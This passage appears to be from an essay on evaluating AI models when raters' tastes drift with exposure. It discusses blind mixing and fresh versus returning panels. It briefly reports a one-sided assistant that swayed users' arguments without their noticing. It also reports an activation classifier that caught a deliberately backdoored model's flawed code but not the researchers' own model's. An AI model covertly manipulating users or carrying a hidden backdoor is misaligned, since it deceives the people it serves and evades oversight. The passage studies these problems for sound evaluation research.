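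Developers also need to compare models fairly when raters' tastes may be changing. *DeepDrummer* (Alain, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns one person's taste in drum loops. Each of 25 participants rated 80 loops as "like" or "dislike" while a small neural network learned from the ratings. Participants might have become more generous after ten minutes of listening, even if the network had learned nothing. The researchers therefore generated 60 new loops, half with the untrained network and half with the trained one, and played them in random order without identifying the source. Participants liked 37% of the loops from the untrained network and about 54% of those from the trained one.

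Blind mixing ensures that if participants became more or less generous overall, the change affects both models equally. It does not measure that change, because participants gave all 60 ratings after the exposure. It also does not rule out that ten minutes of the system's loops made participants like that kind of loop more. Playing the same 60 loops to new listeners would help if the system is meant to suit a group's tastes, but a stranger's opinion is little evidence about a system built for one person.

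Suppose that, in a blind test, returning raters prefer the late model's answers to the early model's 72% of the time, and fresh raters do so 60% of the time. Both groups prefer the late model, but their preference rates differ by 12 percentage points. If the developer chose at random which raters would return, exposure to earlier models caused that difference. Otherwise, the difference may exist only because raters who liked the models stayed.

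These designs detect changed preferences better than they detect misleading answers. An invented quotation can fool a fresh panel as easily as a returning one, so detecting the third kind of influence requires questions with known answers, or experts with enough time to check. Wen and colleagues' evidence suggests that automatic detection is not yet a substitute. A classifier that read a model's internal activations was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a deliberately backdoored model, but little better than guessing on programs from their own model.

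### When a change in taste is legitimate

One might object that exposure often makes raters better. Someone who has read thousands of chatbot answers may have learned to distrust a confident tone, look for invented references and value a short reply. We don't usually call it a distortion when experience changes people's taste in music, food or prose. On this view, the fresh panel's preferences are less informed, and correcting the labels toward $p_0$ would discard what the raters have learned.

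The objection is right that unexposed preferences have no special authority, but it is much less convincing as a reason to accept whatever exposed raters say. Most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants thought the one-sided assistant was balanced, and only about 20% of those who disagreed with it believed that it had influenced their argument. It's hard to call a change informed when the person doesn't know what caused it. Evaluation also becomes circular when raters judge a company's new model by a standard they learned from its predecessor. Rising approval would then be poor evidence of improvement, even if every rater were sincere.

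The developer can test part of this disagreement by giving fresh raters the information that experienced raters claim to have, for instance by marking which references are invented, without months of exposure to the model's style. If their labels then match those of the experienced raters, information probably accounts for the difference, and the developer has good reason to use the newer preferences. If the difference remains, habit is a more likely explanation. The developer can also check whether experienced raters make fewer mistakes on questions with known answers.

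When raters judge tone, warmth or humour, there may be no relevant fact to give them. Someone who has grown used to an assistant's manner and says on reflection that they like it has a fair claim to get it. But a new user who prefers a different manner has an equally fair claim, and we cannot tell from the labels whose preference the reward model should follow.
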